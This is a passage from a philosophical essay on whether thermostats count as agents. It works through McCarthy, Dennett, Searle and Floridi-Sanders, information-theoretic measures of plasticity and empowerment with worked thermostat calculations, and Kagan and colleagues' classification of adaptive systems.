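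Now suppose that engineers improve the thermostat. They add an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. They teach it some geography, so that it can infer from being in Winnipeg in December that it is probably somewhere cold. They also let it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a building, since a water tank contains nothing that corresponds to shivering people or a Canadian winter. Eventually, only one interpretation of its internal states is workable in practice, although others remain possible in principle. Dennett cites with approval McCarthy's similar point that a very short coded message may have two quite different solutions, but a long one almost never does.

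By this stage, each of the device's states suits only a very specific environment. If someone moves the device, it detects the change and enters a state that suits its new surroundings. The simple thermostat can't do this, and would go on switching in the same way if someone connected it to a train. Dennett thinks people are referring to this tight fit between states and surroundings when they say an organism represents its environment.

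Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which representation begins. A simple thermostat has a minimally demanding representation of the world, fancier thermostats and household robots have more demanding ones, and people are further along the same scale. Even a person's beliefs fit more than one possible world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except for an undetectable difference, such as the chemical makeup of its water. Someone who switched places overnight with their double there would never know. Dennett concludes that we differ from thermostats only in degree, but so greatly that understanding how a thermostat works inside gives very little help in understanding how a person does.

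The lack of a sharp boundary makes it harder to say why a thermostat has no beliefs at all, but it doesn't follow that the thermostat has a few. People can go bald one hair at a time without having been slightly bald to begin with. The unity condition suggests one way to draw a rough line. Dennett's enriched thermostat can detect cold by sight, hearing or working it out from the date, and can respond by buying fuel or checking for draughts. A desire for warmth would unite these behaviours, as a desire for food unites the animal's. So someone could accept the enriched thermostat as an agent and still deny that an ordinary thermostat is one.

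### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) quotes McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, and argues that accepting this would be fatal to a science of the mind. He thinks such a science has to explain what distinguishes things with minds from things without them, and one of its starting points is that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, then the telephone and the light switch probably do too, which would put minds everywhere and leave no such distinction to explain.

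Searle adds that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and he thinks a thermostat isn't even a candidate for states like these. He takes people to be speaking metaphorically when they say that thermostats perceive changes in temperature, and he thinks the metaphor comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

Searle also points out that a stomach processes information at some level of description, and that an observer can treat food as its input and the products of digestion as its output. But he assumes that nobody wants to say that the stomach understands anything. A defender of the information criterion would have to call the stomach an agent, because its output depends on its input.

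Searle's objection has the same form as the argument against the information criterion: a theory implies that thermostats have some property, thermostats plainly lack it, and so the theory is false. Both arguments are weak at the second premise. Searle says that he asserts without argument that thermostats have no beliefs, so his objection gives McCarthy and Dennett little reason to change their minds.

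In his reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denies that all machinery has beliefs. He argues that ascribing beliefs is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, and that thermostats sometimes meet this condition while telephones and light switches don't. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. This explanation makes good use of concepts the child already has. McCarthy also compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which we include in the number system even though nobody needs such a system to deal with no objects or with one.

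The reply separates thermostats from telephones, but it doesn't restore Searle's distinction between things with minds and everything else. It also makes the thermostat's status depend partly on what somebody knows, because the candle explanation is less useful to an engineer than to a child. As for nervous and superstitious beliefs, McCarthy had already declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". He argued that machines have "rather varied little minds" and that we should ascribe mental qualities to them one at a time.

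Dennett can reply that his theory does explain how people differ from thermostats. People have far more connections to the world, and far more varied ones, which leave very little room for alternative interpretations of their beliefs. This would not satisfy Searle, who accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says that he understands German less well than French, but thinks that an adding machine understands nothing at all. They disagree about whether the thermostat belongs at the bottom of the scale or not on it at all. Watching thermostats more closely would not settle this, because both sides already agree about how thermostats behave.

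### Agents without beliefs

Searle's objection is about beliefs, so it doesn't affect accounts of agency that don't require them. One such account is the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes in two versions. The 1995 version defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The 2020 version replaces "effectors" with "actuators". A thermostat qualifies under both, with its metal strip as the sensor and its switch as the actuator.

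A broad definition like this is convenient for people who build many kinds of system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that the conditions for agency are significantly looser in AI than for humans, and describes the thermostat's decisions as purely reactive, with no model of the world except the one implicit in its design. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) also notes that some approaches in AI extend agency to thermostats, but it addresses agents that deliberate using a model, and sets aside the "broad and metaphorical" sense in which a thermostat is like an agent. The textbook definition shows that "agent" has an established technical use that covers thermostats, but this is weak evidence about agency in the narrower sense.

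Researchers who study multi-agent systems often emphasise autonomy instead. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) points out that a thermostat fully satisfies one definition of autonomy, which requires that an agent can act without direct intervention by people or other agents and can control its own actions and internal state. The paper argues that autonomy should apply to particular attributes and not to the agent as a whole. We could then call a thermostat autonomous about whether the heater is on, but not about the set-point, which its owner chooses.

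Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a harder test with three conditions. An agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (in their sense, it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). They want a concept of agency, including moral agency, that doesn't depend on free will or mental states. The test also doesn't explicitly require a goal, as *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes, so a set-point doesn't help the thermostat pass.

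A basic thermostat is interactive, but it seems to fail the other two conditions, because its switch moves only when the temperature changes and its rule stays the same. A thermostat with a clock that learns when its owners get up and adjusts its schedule has a better claim to be an agent. But Floridi and Sanders apply their test only at a chosen "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer takes into account. If an observer records whether the heater is on but not the temperature, even the basic thermostat appears to change state without a stimulus. If the observer also ignores the owner turning the dial, the thermostat's rule appears to change too. An observer who can read the learning thermostat's program, however, may find that it adjusts its schedule by a fixed rule.

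Luciano Floridi has since argued that AI in general is a new kind of agency. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, he thinks AI systems act effectively and solve problems without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Someone who accepts this can agree with Searle that thermostats have no beliefs and still ask whether they are agents.

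### Goals and predictions compared with bits

None of these arguments relies on mutual information alone. McCarthy requires a goal, Dennett predictive success, and Floridi and Sanders autonomy and adaptability. Russell and Norvig's definition comes closest to the information criterion because it mentions no goal. But it still requires perception and action, not just a statistical dependence between input and output.

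We can see the difference by applying Dennett's strategy to the switches from the first section, again in a room that is cold half the time. Suppose someone predicts what each heater will do by assuming that the heater has true beliefs about the room and wants to keep it at the set-point.

| Switch | I(Input; Output) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 bit | 100% |
| Somewhat faulty | 0.531 bits | 90% |
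| Nearly random | about 0.0003 bits | 51% |
| Random, like a coin toss | 0 bits | 50% |
| Stuck on | 0 bits | 50% |
| Reversed | 1 bit | 0% |

The nearly random switch meets the information criterion, but the strategy does not predict it reliably. The reversed switch is a harder case, because a predictor who assumed that it wanted the room as far from the set-point as possible would always be right. Dennett discourages this assumption, because the predictor should attribute the desires that a system ought to have, and bizarre or harmful ones need a special explanation. Whether we say that the reversed switch has a perverse goal or that it is broken, we distinguish it from the perfect switch by what it is for, which mutual information does not measure.

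McCarthy's thermostat may carry less information than a faulty one, even when it is working as it should. When the temperature is within a degree of the set-point, it leaves the heater as it is, so the heater may be on or off depending on what happened earlier. Suppose that the room is too cold a quarter of the time, too hot a quarter of the time and OK the other half, and that the heater is on half the time when the room is OK. The mutual information is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, slightly less than the 0.531 bits of the switch that is wrong 10% of the time.

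McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace someone has cut. The furnace no longer responds to the room, but he would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help someone repair it.

The information criterion also counts thermometers and sunlit rocks as agents, and McCarthy's and Dennett's views on thermostats do little to support that. A thermometer has no goal of its own. A rock warms up in the sun, but ascribing beliefs about the sun to it would explain nothing that its temperature doesn't. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about thermostats and still reject the information criterion because of the rock.

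## The proposal that information flowing both ways makes an agent

Rocks and thermometers are easy counterexamples because information passes through them in only one direction. Sunlight warms a rock, but the rock's warmth has no effect on the sunlight. One could therefore strengthen the information criterion by also requiring an agent's outputs to affect its later inputs.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as the influence of a system's observations on its actions, and empowerment as the influence of its actions on its later observations. They measure both in bits, and speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if both are above zero. This is the closest published proposal to the information criterion, but it is stronger, because it makes the two flows necessary for agency as well as sufficient. The paper's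 theorems don't depend on this speculation.

### From empowerment to feedback

Empowerment is the older of the two ideas. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for something that any organism or robot could usefully pursue when it had no particular task. They noticed that animals seeking status, people seeking money, and good Othello players seeking positions with many possible moves are all keeping their options open.

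To measure this, they treat the path from an agent's actions to its own sensor as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions, and its sensor "receives" a reading n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the actions could carry about the reading:

E = max I(A₁…Aₙ; S)

Here S is the later sensor reading, and the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to action sequences. If an agent has a hundred actions but always senses the same result, its empowerment is zero.

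Suppose an agent on an endless grid can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring squares, and can sense where it is. Its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach, which is 2.32 bits for one step (log₂ 5), 3.70 bits for two (log₂ 13) and 5.93 bits for five. A box that the agent can push raises the five-step figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now change the box's position as well as its own. The gain disappears if the agent can't sense the box, because only effects that reach the agent's sensor count towards its empowerment.

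Because empowerment is a maximum, it describes what an agent could do rather than what it does. Taking the maximum also makes the measure causal, unlike ordinary mutual information. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity assumes complete control over the channel's input, like the control an experimenter has when setting the input by coin toss.

The formula assumes that the agent settles on its sequence of actions in advance, but each time a thermostat switches, it responds to a reading that its earlier switching helped to produce. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) extends empowerment to cases with feedback. Ordinary mutual information between the full sequences of actions and readings would be misleading in these cases, because it would include the influence of the readings on the actions. Capdepuy replaces it with directed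 information, which separates that influence from the influence of the actions on the readings.

### Directed information

The information theorist James Massey defined directed information in 1990, building on Hans Marko's theory of two-way communication from the 1970s. Suppose X and Y take turns to send symbols, with X going first. To find out how much X influences Y, try to predict each of Y's symbols twice. The first prediction uses only Y's own earlier symbols. The second also uses everything that X has sent so far. The difference between the two uncertainties is a conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), where Z is what the predictor knew to begin with. Directed information adds up these differences over all the steps:

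I(X→Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

The formula for the other direction swaps X and Y and includes Y's symbols only up to Yᵢ₋₁, because X sends its i-th symbol before Y does. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the directed information in the two directions adds up to the ordinary mutual information between the complete sequences, a result known as the conservation law of directed information. If Y never responds to X, all the mutual information flows from Y to X.

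Abel and colleagues generalise the measure to cover any two stretches of time, so it can measure, for example, how much this morning's observations influence this afternoon's actions. Their version also conditions on what happened before the chosen stretches. Otherwise, if an early event fixed both a later action and a later observation, one could appear to influence the other. They prove that a similar conservation law holds for the generalised measure.

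### Plasticity and its two theorems

In this framework, an agent is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the history of actions and observations. The plasticity of an agent in a particular environment is the directed information from its observations to its actions, I(O→A). The paper's general definition is the maximum of this quantity over a set of environments, and the single-environment definition is the case where the set has one member.

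A lemma in the paper states exactly when plasticity is positive. Over a complete run, there must be at least one step i at which

H(Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁) > H(Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁, O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

A system has positive plasticity when someone who already knows its past actions can predict its next action better by also learning what it has observed. This is a stricter test than responsiveness. The heater on a timer has zero plasticity because its actions depend only on how much time has passed. The bacterium that cannot sense the chemical around it also has zero plasticity, because knowing its past observations doesn't help predict its next movement once its past movements are known. The framework gets these cases right partly by assuming that an agent's rule depends only on the shared history, which rules out a hidden common cause. A system that always does the same thing also has zero plasticity, as does one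 that acts at random.

Empowerment is the same quantity as plasticity but in the opposite direction, I(A→O), and its general form takes a maximum over a set of agents. The framework defines both agent and environment as rules from histories to probabilities, so the two labels are interchangeable. The agent's observations are the environment's outputs, and the agent's actions are the environment's inputs. Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice responds to Bob as much as Bob influences her. The abstract of the NeurIPS version is more modest, describing plasticity and empowerment as one measure with the direction reversed.

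The paper's other main theorem limits the sum of plasticity and empowerment. By the conservation law, the two quantities over the same pair of intervals add up to the information that actions and observations share, which can't exceed what either sequence can carry. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit is 1 bit per step, and an agent with the full bit of plasticity has no empowerment. The paper's proof uses an environment that emits symbols at random and an agent that copies each one, so the observations fully determine the agent's actions but aren't influenced by them.

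Below the limit, an agent can increase its plasticity and empowerment at the same time. It can also alternate between them, as an explorer does when it acts to see what happens and then responds to the result. But together, this theorem and the speculation about agency have the odd implication that an input-output system would not be an agent if it reached the limit of either plasticity or empowerment over its whole life.

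### A thermostat that is right nine times in ten

We can apply the proposal to a thermostat whose switch is correct 90% of the time. To keep the calculation short, we assume that the room's state at the next reading depends only on the heater, not on the room's earlier state. The room is warm with probability 0.9 if the heater is on, and cold with probability 0.9 if the heater is off. Real rooms change more slowly.

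Start with plasticity. An observer who knows only that the heater was on at the last step can guess that the room is now warm and that the heater will go off. The guess is right if the room and the switch both behave as expected, or if both fail and the errors cancel, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The observer's uncertainty is therefore H(0.18), or 0.680 bits. Learning the actual state of the room raises the chance of a correct guess to 0.9 and lowers the uncertainty to H(0.1), or 0.469 bits. So the plasticity is

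H(0.18) − H(0.1) = 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits per step

This is less than half of the 0.531 bits of ordinary mutual information between the room and the heater's next state. The rest was already predictable from the heater's own past, because the heater largely determined the room's state.

Empowerment is also 0.211 bits per step, apart from a small difference at the first step, when there is no earlier reading. An observer who knows that the room was warm at the last reading can predict that it will be cold at the next, again with probability 0.82. Learning what the heater did in between raises this probability to 0.9. The two quantities add up to 0.422 bits, well below the limit of 1 bit.

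Both quantities are above zero, so the noisy thermostat is an agent according to the proposal. Requiring a return flow excludes the thermometer but not the thermostat.

The proposal also implies that if the thermostat is an agent, so is the room. The thermostat's plasticity is the room's empowerment and vice versa, so the room also has 0.211 bits of each. The same symmetry holds for every system and environment in the framework. This is not a problem in the poker game, where the environment is another player, but someone who finds it odd to call a thermostat an agent will find it odder to call the air in the house one. A defender could add a condition that distinguishes the two sides. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account of minimal agency the paper cites, require such an asymmetry, but information flow alone does not provide it.

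### A thermostat that is never wrong

Repairing the switch makes the heater always come on when the room is cold and go off when it is warm. The room remains as unreliable as before, but plasticity rises to 0.469 bits per step because the reading now removes all of the observer's uncertainty about the heater.

Empowerment falls to zero. The observer who measures it already knows every past reading, and these now determine exactly what the heater has done. Being told the heater's state adds nothing, so it can't improve the prediction of the next reading. Every term in the sum is zero, provided that the rule also fixes the heater's first setting. (If a coin toss decides the first setting, the total is 0.531 bits however long the thermostat runs, which would technically be enough to make it an agent.)

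This result depends on measuring the empowerment of one particular rule. The paper defines empowerment as a maximum over a set of possible agents, so its value depends on the set. If the set contains only the repaired thermostat, the empowerment is zero. If it contains every possible rule for controlling the heater, the empowerment is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits per step, which a heater controlled by coin tosses achieves.

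| Switch | Plasticity (bits per step) | Empowerment (bits per step) | Agent? | Agent if we use maximum empowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.469 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Wrong 1% of the time | 0.413 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.211 | 0.211 | Yes | Yes |
| Random, like a coin toss | 0 | 0.531 | No | No |
| Stuck on | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Wrong 90% of the time | 0.211 | 0.211 | Yes | Yes |
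| Always wrong | 0.469 | 0 | No | Yes |

Capdepuy calls these two quantities potential and actual information flow. Klyubin's empowerment measures potential flow, since it does not depend on what the agent's controller actually does. Abel and colleagues allow for both when they discuss what could have happened otherwise. When they speculate about agency, they do not specify which must be positive.

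Actual flow fits better. The mirror result and the limit on the sum both concern a single agent in a single environment. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel (2025) defines both quantities without a maximum. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a report on Abel's talk to a research group, Hadi (2026) also notes that Abel was mainly concerned with the actual empowerment of individual agents.

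Whether a particular system is an agent ought to depend on that system, which is a good reason not to switch to the maximum. The maximum depends only on the room and the available actions, so it describes what some controller could do with the heater. Every heater in the table therefore has the same maximum empowerment of 0.531 bits, including the one that is stuck on.

Doina Precup, who co-wrote the original paper, and Jeremy Lucas found the same pattern in a computed example in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026). They look for rules of behaviour that maximise plasticity, and prove that each step of their method need only search deterministic rules. Their simplest test has two states and two actions, and the agent's choice strongly affects what happens next in only one of the states. The rule their method finds has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no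 empowerment, whereas the rule that maximises empowerment is partly random.

In a larger test, the agent can enter a room where it moves freely or one where every action sends it to a random place. The agent that maximises plasticity heads for the random room. It has more to respond to there, although its choice of action doesn't affect where it ends up.

### What noise adds

The proposal therefore implies that a thermostat is an agent if its error rate is above zero and below 50%. One that is wrong 1% of the time qualifies, but one that is never wrong does not. If a contact in the switch of a thermostat that was never wrong corrodes and occasionally fails to close, the proposal implies that the fault has made the thermostat an agent, though its owner would say that it has become slightly worse at its job.

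The noise matters because actual empowerment measures only the information that actions add to past observations. A faulty contact makes the heater's state a little unpredictable, so knowing it adds information. But the fault doesn't change the heater's physical effect on the room. If an experimenter switched either heater on and off by hand, the room would follow 90% of the time. The perfect thermostat therefore scores zero even though it influences the room, because its influence adds no information for someone who already has the readings.

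One could defend the result by arguing that an agent has to contribute something of its own. A perfect thermostat only passes on what the room has done to it, and perhaps a system whose observations completely fix its actions originates nothing. This idea has some merit, and it resembles a common worry about free will and determinism. But the randomness added by a corroded contact is a poor candidate for the missing contribution, because the thermostat doesn't control it and it serves no purpose of the thermostat's own.

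The problem is worse for more capable systems. If the history of the game determines every move a chess program makes, the program has no actual empowerment, however often it wins. If its programmers let it choose at random between equally good moves, it gains some. It would be strange for its status as an agent to depend on how it breaks ties. Using maximum empowerment avoids this problem but ignores how the program plays.

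Whether a system is deterministic can also depend on how an observer describes it. A switch might respond exactly to the temperature while the observer's log records only whole degrees. When the log shows 20, the true temperature may be slightly above or below the set-point, so the heater will seem to go on and off unpredictably. The same thermostat could then have zero empowerment in a precise log and positive empowerment in a rough one. The same group discusses this kind of dependence in separate work on reference frames.

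If the room had no noise of its own and followed the heater perfectly, the thermostat's plasticity would be zero by the same reasoning. The proposal therefore requires both the thermostat and the room to be unpredictable. This makes good sense as a condition for two systems to exchange new information, but ordinary ideas of an agent don't seem to give noise this role.

### Pursuing empowerment

A thermostat can have empowerment without seeking it, since it follows the same rule whether or not doing so will leave it with more options later. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge examine whether seeking empowerment could enable a system to meet two requirements for intentional agency that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009. The first is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system generates and sustains its own identity.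 The second is adaptivity, the ability to regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive. Guckelsberger and Salge don't try to establish that meeting both requirements would be enough for intentional agency.

On autonomy, Guckelsberger and Salge argue that a system must be able to act and to sense the results to secure whatever keeps it going. When its empowerment falls to zero, it can no longer rescue itself, so they treat zero as the boundary of its survival. By keeping its empowerment above zero, the system also preserves its ability to keep doing so. They take this circularity to be the kind of self-maintenance that the autonomy requirement describes.

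Empowerment is relevant to adaptivity mainly because it comes in degrees and is forward-looking. An agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind is equally alive in the middle and at the edge, but at the edge it is more likely to be blown off and lose all its options. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore tend to keep to the middle without being told that falling is bad. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment sustained themselves even when energy was scarce.

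The study acknowledges two important gaps. First, maximising empowerment can't by itself give a system a precarious existence, one that will end unless the system keeps working to maintain it. That precariousness has to come from how the system is built or from its environment. Second, the argument assumes that a boundary already exists between the agent and the world, and it is unclear whether a self-constituting agent that emerged in this way would maintain one.

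A working thermostat has positive potential empowerment from one year to the next, but only because its owner repairs the wiring and pays for the fuel. So empowerment staying above zero isn't enough to show that a system is autonomous. The system itself must keep it there, and measuring empowerment in bits can't establish that, because it is a claim about how the system is organised.

The study also uses potential empowerment, which conflicts with the biconditional. A system could reliably steer towards the states that offer it the most options while choosing every action by a deterministic rule. It would be very good at pursuing potential empowerment but have no actual empowerment. On the single-rule reading, it would not be an agent, although it comes much closer to having a purpose than the thermostat with the corroded contact.

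### What the proposal leaves open

Abel and colleagues leave a full conceptual analysis of agency to future work and refer readers to other discussions, including that of Barandiaran and colleagues. They also leave open which axioms a measure of plasticity should satisfy and how both quantities relate to causation. In the talk that Hadi reports, Abel warned that information and causation do not always coincide, and mentioned that a colleague, Jonathan Richens, was thinking about an explicitly causal version of the tension between the two quantities.

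Abel also described plasticity and empowerment as only part of an account of agency, since they leave out goals, intentions and internal models. In the last rows of the table, a switch that is wrong 90% of the time has exactly the same plasticity and empowerment as one that is right 90% of the time, although it tends to heat a warm room and leave a cold one unheated. One suggestion in the talk for adding goals was to treat reward as a special part of what the agent observes and measure how strongly the agent responds to it. Abel pointed out that this still wouldn't show that the agent's influence and adaptation serve any goal. An observer can't simply infer a goal from the behaviour either, because any behaviour is consistent with many goals, including the trivial goal of doing exactly what the system did.

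The word "plasticity" also implies more than the formula requires. Abel's blog post describes it as the capacity to adapt, but under the formula a thermostat has plasticity simply because the heater's state depends on the temperature, even though its rule for switching the heater never changes. Abel and colleagues note that one could instead measure the directed information from a system's observations to its policy, the rule by which it selects actions. That quantity is zero for a basic thermostat, with or without noise in the switch.

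## The view that an agent must change how it responds

A basic thermostat always follows the same rule. One explanation of why it isn't an agent is that an agent can change how it responds based on what has happened. If so, the information criterion is false, since a system can carry a full bit from input to output under a rule that never changes.

Kagan and colleagues argue that only systems that revise their own processing can be agents. They classify systems by how they process information because behaviour alone may not show how a system works. The best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems that behave alike may work in very different ways.

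### Three classes of system

Write x for a system's input and R for its response. (Kagan and colleagues use I for the input, which would be confusing here because I also stands for mutual information.) A Class I system reacts without memory:

R(t) = α(t)x(t) + ε(t)

The gain, α(t), is how strongly the system responds. It may drift over time, but it doesn't depend on the input. The last term, ε(t), is random noise that averages to zero. Someone who knows the gain can work out the input from the response, apart from the noise. Examples of such systems include an ordinary resistor, a simple reflex and a Rube Goldberg machine, however elaborate.

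A Class II system has a memory but follows a fixed rule:

R(t) = T[x(t)] + ε(t)

T is an operation that can filter or reshape the input. Its result can depend on an internal state that holds traces of earlier inputs, but the operation itself stays the same. One example is an electronic filter that smooths out rapid changes. Kagan and colleagues tentatively add a form of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. These people report no sense of agency over their responses.

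A Class III system alters its own rule:

R(t) = T_t[x(t)] + ε(t)

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R(t))

After each response, G updates the operation, so the same input may produce a different response next time. Examples include models of biological neural networks and Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

A system belongs to the highest class of process it contains. Kagan and colleagues hold that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. They also distinguish adaptation from learning, which they tie to a goal or a reward, so a Class III system doesn't have to improve at anything.

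### A switch and two memristors

Kagan and colleagues simulated one system from each class. Their Class I example is a "thermostatic switch" whose gain alternates between an "on" value and an "off" value. The Class II example is a memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. An internal state, η, moves the resistance between a high limit and a low one. Current pushes the state up, and without current it decays:

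dη/dt = c × current − a × η

where c and a are constants.

The Class III example is a memristor that multiplies the incoming signal by an amplitude and adds a bias, both of which adjust slowly. The amplitude changes when the device's recent activity is more or less variable than a target level. The bias changes when the average internal state is above or below another target.

| Test | Thermostatic switch | Memristor | Adaptive memristor |
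|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against a repeating input | Two fixed straight lines | A loop that retraces itself | A loop that shifts and changes shape |
| Local gain as the input speeds up | Constant | Constant after a short settling period | Falls at first, then rises clearly |
| Lag between input and output | Zero | Small and constant | Small but steadily growing |

The loops indicate memory, because the same voltage produces different currents depending on whether it is rising or falling. If the output depended only on the present input, each voltage would produce one current, and the plot would be a line. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop each time, but the adaptive one's loop was still shifting during the last 50 seconds of the simulation. Since the input was repeating, the shift must have come from the device. This is the most convincing of the three tests, although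 a device with a very slowly fading memory would also drift for a while before it settled.

The team measured local gain as the slope of a straight line fitted to each four-second stretch of data while the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The adaptive memristor's gain fell for about 5 seconds and rose markedly at around 30 to 40 seconds. However, a change in gain doesn't show that a rule has changed if the input is changing too. For example, a smoothing filter follows a fixed rule that passes slow signals and blocks fast ones. With a cut-off of 1 cycle per second, its fitted gain would fall from about 1 to about 0.01 over the same sweep.

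The lag test is harder to interpret. A memristor's current is its voltage divided by its resistance, so current and voltage should cross zero at the same moment. The small lags probably arose because the team estimated the crossing times by drawing straight lines between neighbouring data points. If so, the adaptive memristor's growing lag reflects a change in the size of its currents rather than a growing delay.

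### Thermostats in Class I and Class II

The simulated switch is a poor model of a thermostat. It switches by a clock, not by temperature, and its output has no effect on its input. It is more like an amplifier that someone turns up and down on a timetable. The simulation shows what a memoryless device looks like in these tests, but not that a thermostat is one.

Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II. But "bang-bang" is an engineering term for a controller that is always either fully on or fully off, so the two terms describe the same kind of thermostat.

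One way to reconcile the two lists is to suppose that the Class II thermostats have a gap between their switching temperatures. McCarthy's thermostat has a gap extending one degree either side of the set-point. At 20°C, its heater is on if the room was last too cold and off if it was last too hot, so a plot of the heater's state against the temperature would form a loop. In the earlier calculation, the present temperature gave 0.5 bits of information about the heater's state. The other 0.5 bits come from memory of the heater's previous state.

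A thermostat that switches exactly at the set-point has no memory, but it doesn't fit the Class I equation either. With a constant gain, the response should be proportional to the input, but the heater is fully on at both 15°C and 19°C. The equation could produce this only if the gain depended on the temperature, which the definition forbids. An observer also can't work out the exact temperature from whether the heater is on. If the room is equally likely to be at any of 16 temperatures, there are 4 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, and knowing the heater's state removes at most 1 bit.

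The memristor has the opposite problem. Kagan and colleagues say that Class II systems change information in a way that can't be inverted, but an observer can use their equations to recover the memristor's input. The memristor's internal state depends only on its starting state and its past currents, so the observer can calculate the state from a record of the currents. The state gives the resistance, and multiplying the resistance by the current gives the input voltage.

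| System | Memory? | Can the input be recovered? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resistor | No | Yes | I |
| Thermostat that switches exactly at its set-point | No | No | I, according to the list |
| Memristor | Yes | Yes | II |
| McCarthy's thermostat | Yes | No | II, if this is what "bang-bang" means |

Memory is therefore a better way than invertibility to separate the first two classes. The thermostat is not an agent in either class, because its rule stays the same. But the confusion is a problem for a framework meant to sort systems by measurement.

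### A thermostat that learns its household's habits

According to Kagan and colleagues, a thermostat stays in Class I even if it "dynamically adjusts a threshold". This classification is reasonable if a clock or the owner adjusts the threshold, but less so if the thermostat learns.

Suppose a thermostat stores a set-point of 16°C for 6:30 in the morning. The room is at 18°C at that time every day, so the heater stays off, and the owner gets up and turns the dial to 20°C. Each time this happens, the thermostat moves its stored set-point a fifth of the way towards the owner's choice. After n mornings, the set-point is

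20 − 4 × 0.8ⁿ

After four mornings, the thermostat's setpoint is 18.4°C. On the fifth, it heats the room, although it did not do so on the first morning at the same time and room temperature. Its own behaviour helped cause this change, since the owner turned the dial because the thermostat had left the room cold. This fits Kagan and colleagues' verbal description of Class III, in which a system's processing changes because of what followed its earlier behaviour. The learning thermostat would then meet their necessary condition for agency, but that alone would not establish that it is an agent.

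Their equation is less demanding than the description. It makes the new rule depend on the old rule and the response, but has no term for what the response achieved. A switch's contact might wear a little each time it closes, so that the room must be slightly colder before the switch closes again. The switch's rule would then change as a function of its own responses, which would put it in Class III. This doesn't refute Kagan and colleagues, who never say that every Class III system is an agent, but it does mean that a system can satisfy the equation through wear as well as through learning.

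A deeper difficulty is that whether the learning thermostat's rule has changed depends on how we describe the rule. If the rule is "heat the room below 16°C at 6:30", then it has changed. But the thermostat's program has always been to compare the temperature with a stored number and to move that number towards whatever the owner chooses. If we count that program as the rule, then the number is a memory and the rule is fixed, so the thermostat is in Class II. Floridi and Sanders's adaptability condition has the same difficulty.

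Kagan and colleagues use the second kind of description for the ordinary memristor. They put it in Class II because its resistance changes according to a fixed law. But the adaptive memristor's amplitude and bias also change according to fixed laws, so it belongs in Class II too if we count those two variables as part of its internal state. Its bias works rather like a thermostat, since it responds to the difference between an average and a target.

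A defender could use speed to distinguish "adaptation" from "memory", since the adaptive memristor's amplitude and bias change much more slowly than the rest of its state. This distinction is useful in practice, but speed is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose the cut-off. That is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who object to frame-dependent accounts of agency because they think agency should be an objective feature of a system.

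Agents also may not need to be able to change their rules. Someone with amnesia so severe that they form no lasting memories could still order soup instead of salad because it is a cold day. Ordering the soup seems to be an action if anything is. Kagan and colleagues could reply that the person's brain still contains adaptive processes, and that these are enough to put the whole system in Class III. But then the requirement is about what the person's neurons can do, and it doesn't explain why ordering the soup was an action.

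### If the heater cooled the room

A different test is whether a system would change its rule if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, building on Dennett's view that reasons move an agent to act. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

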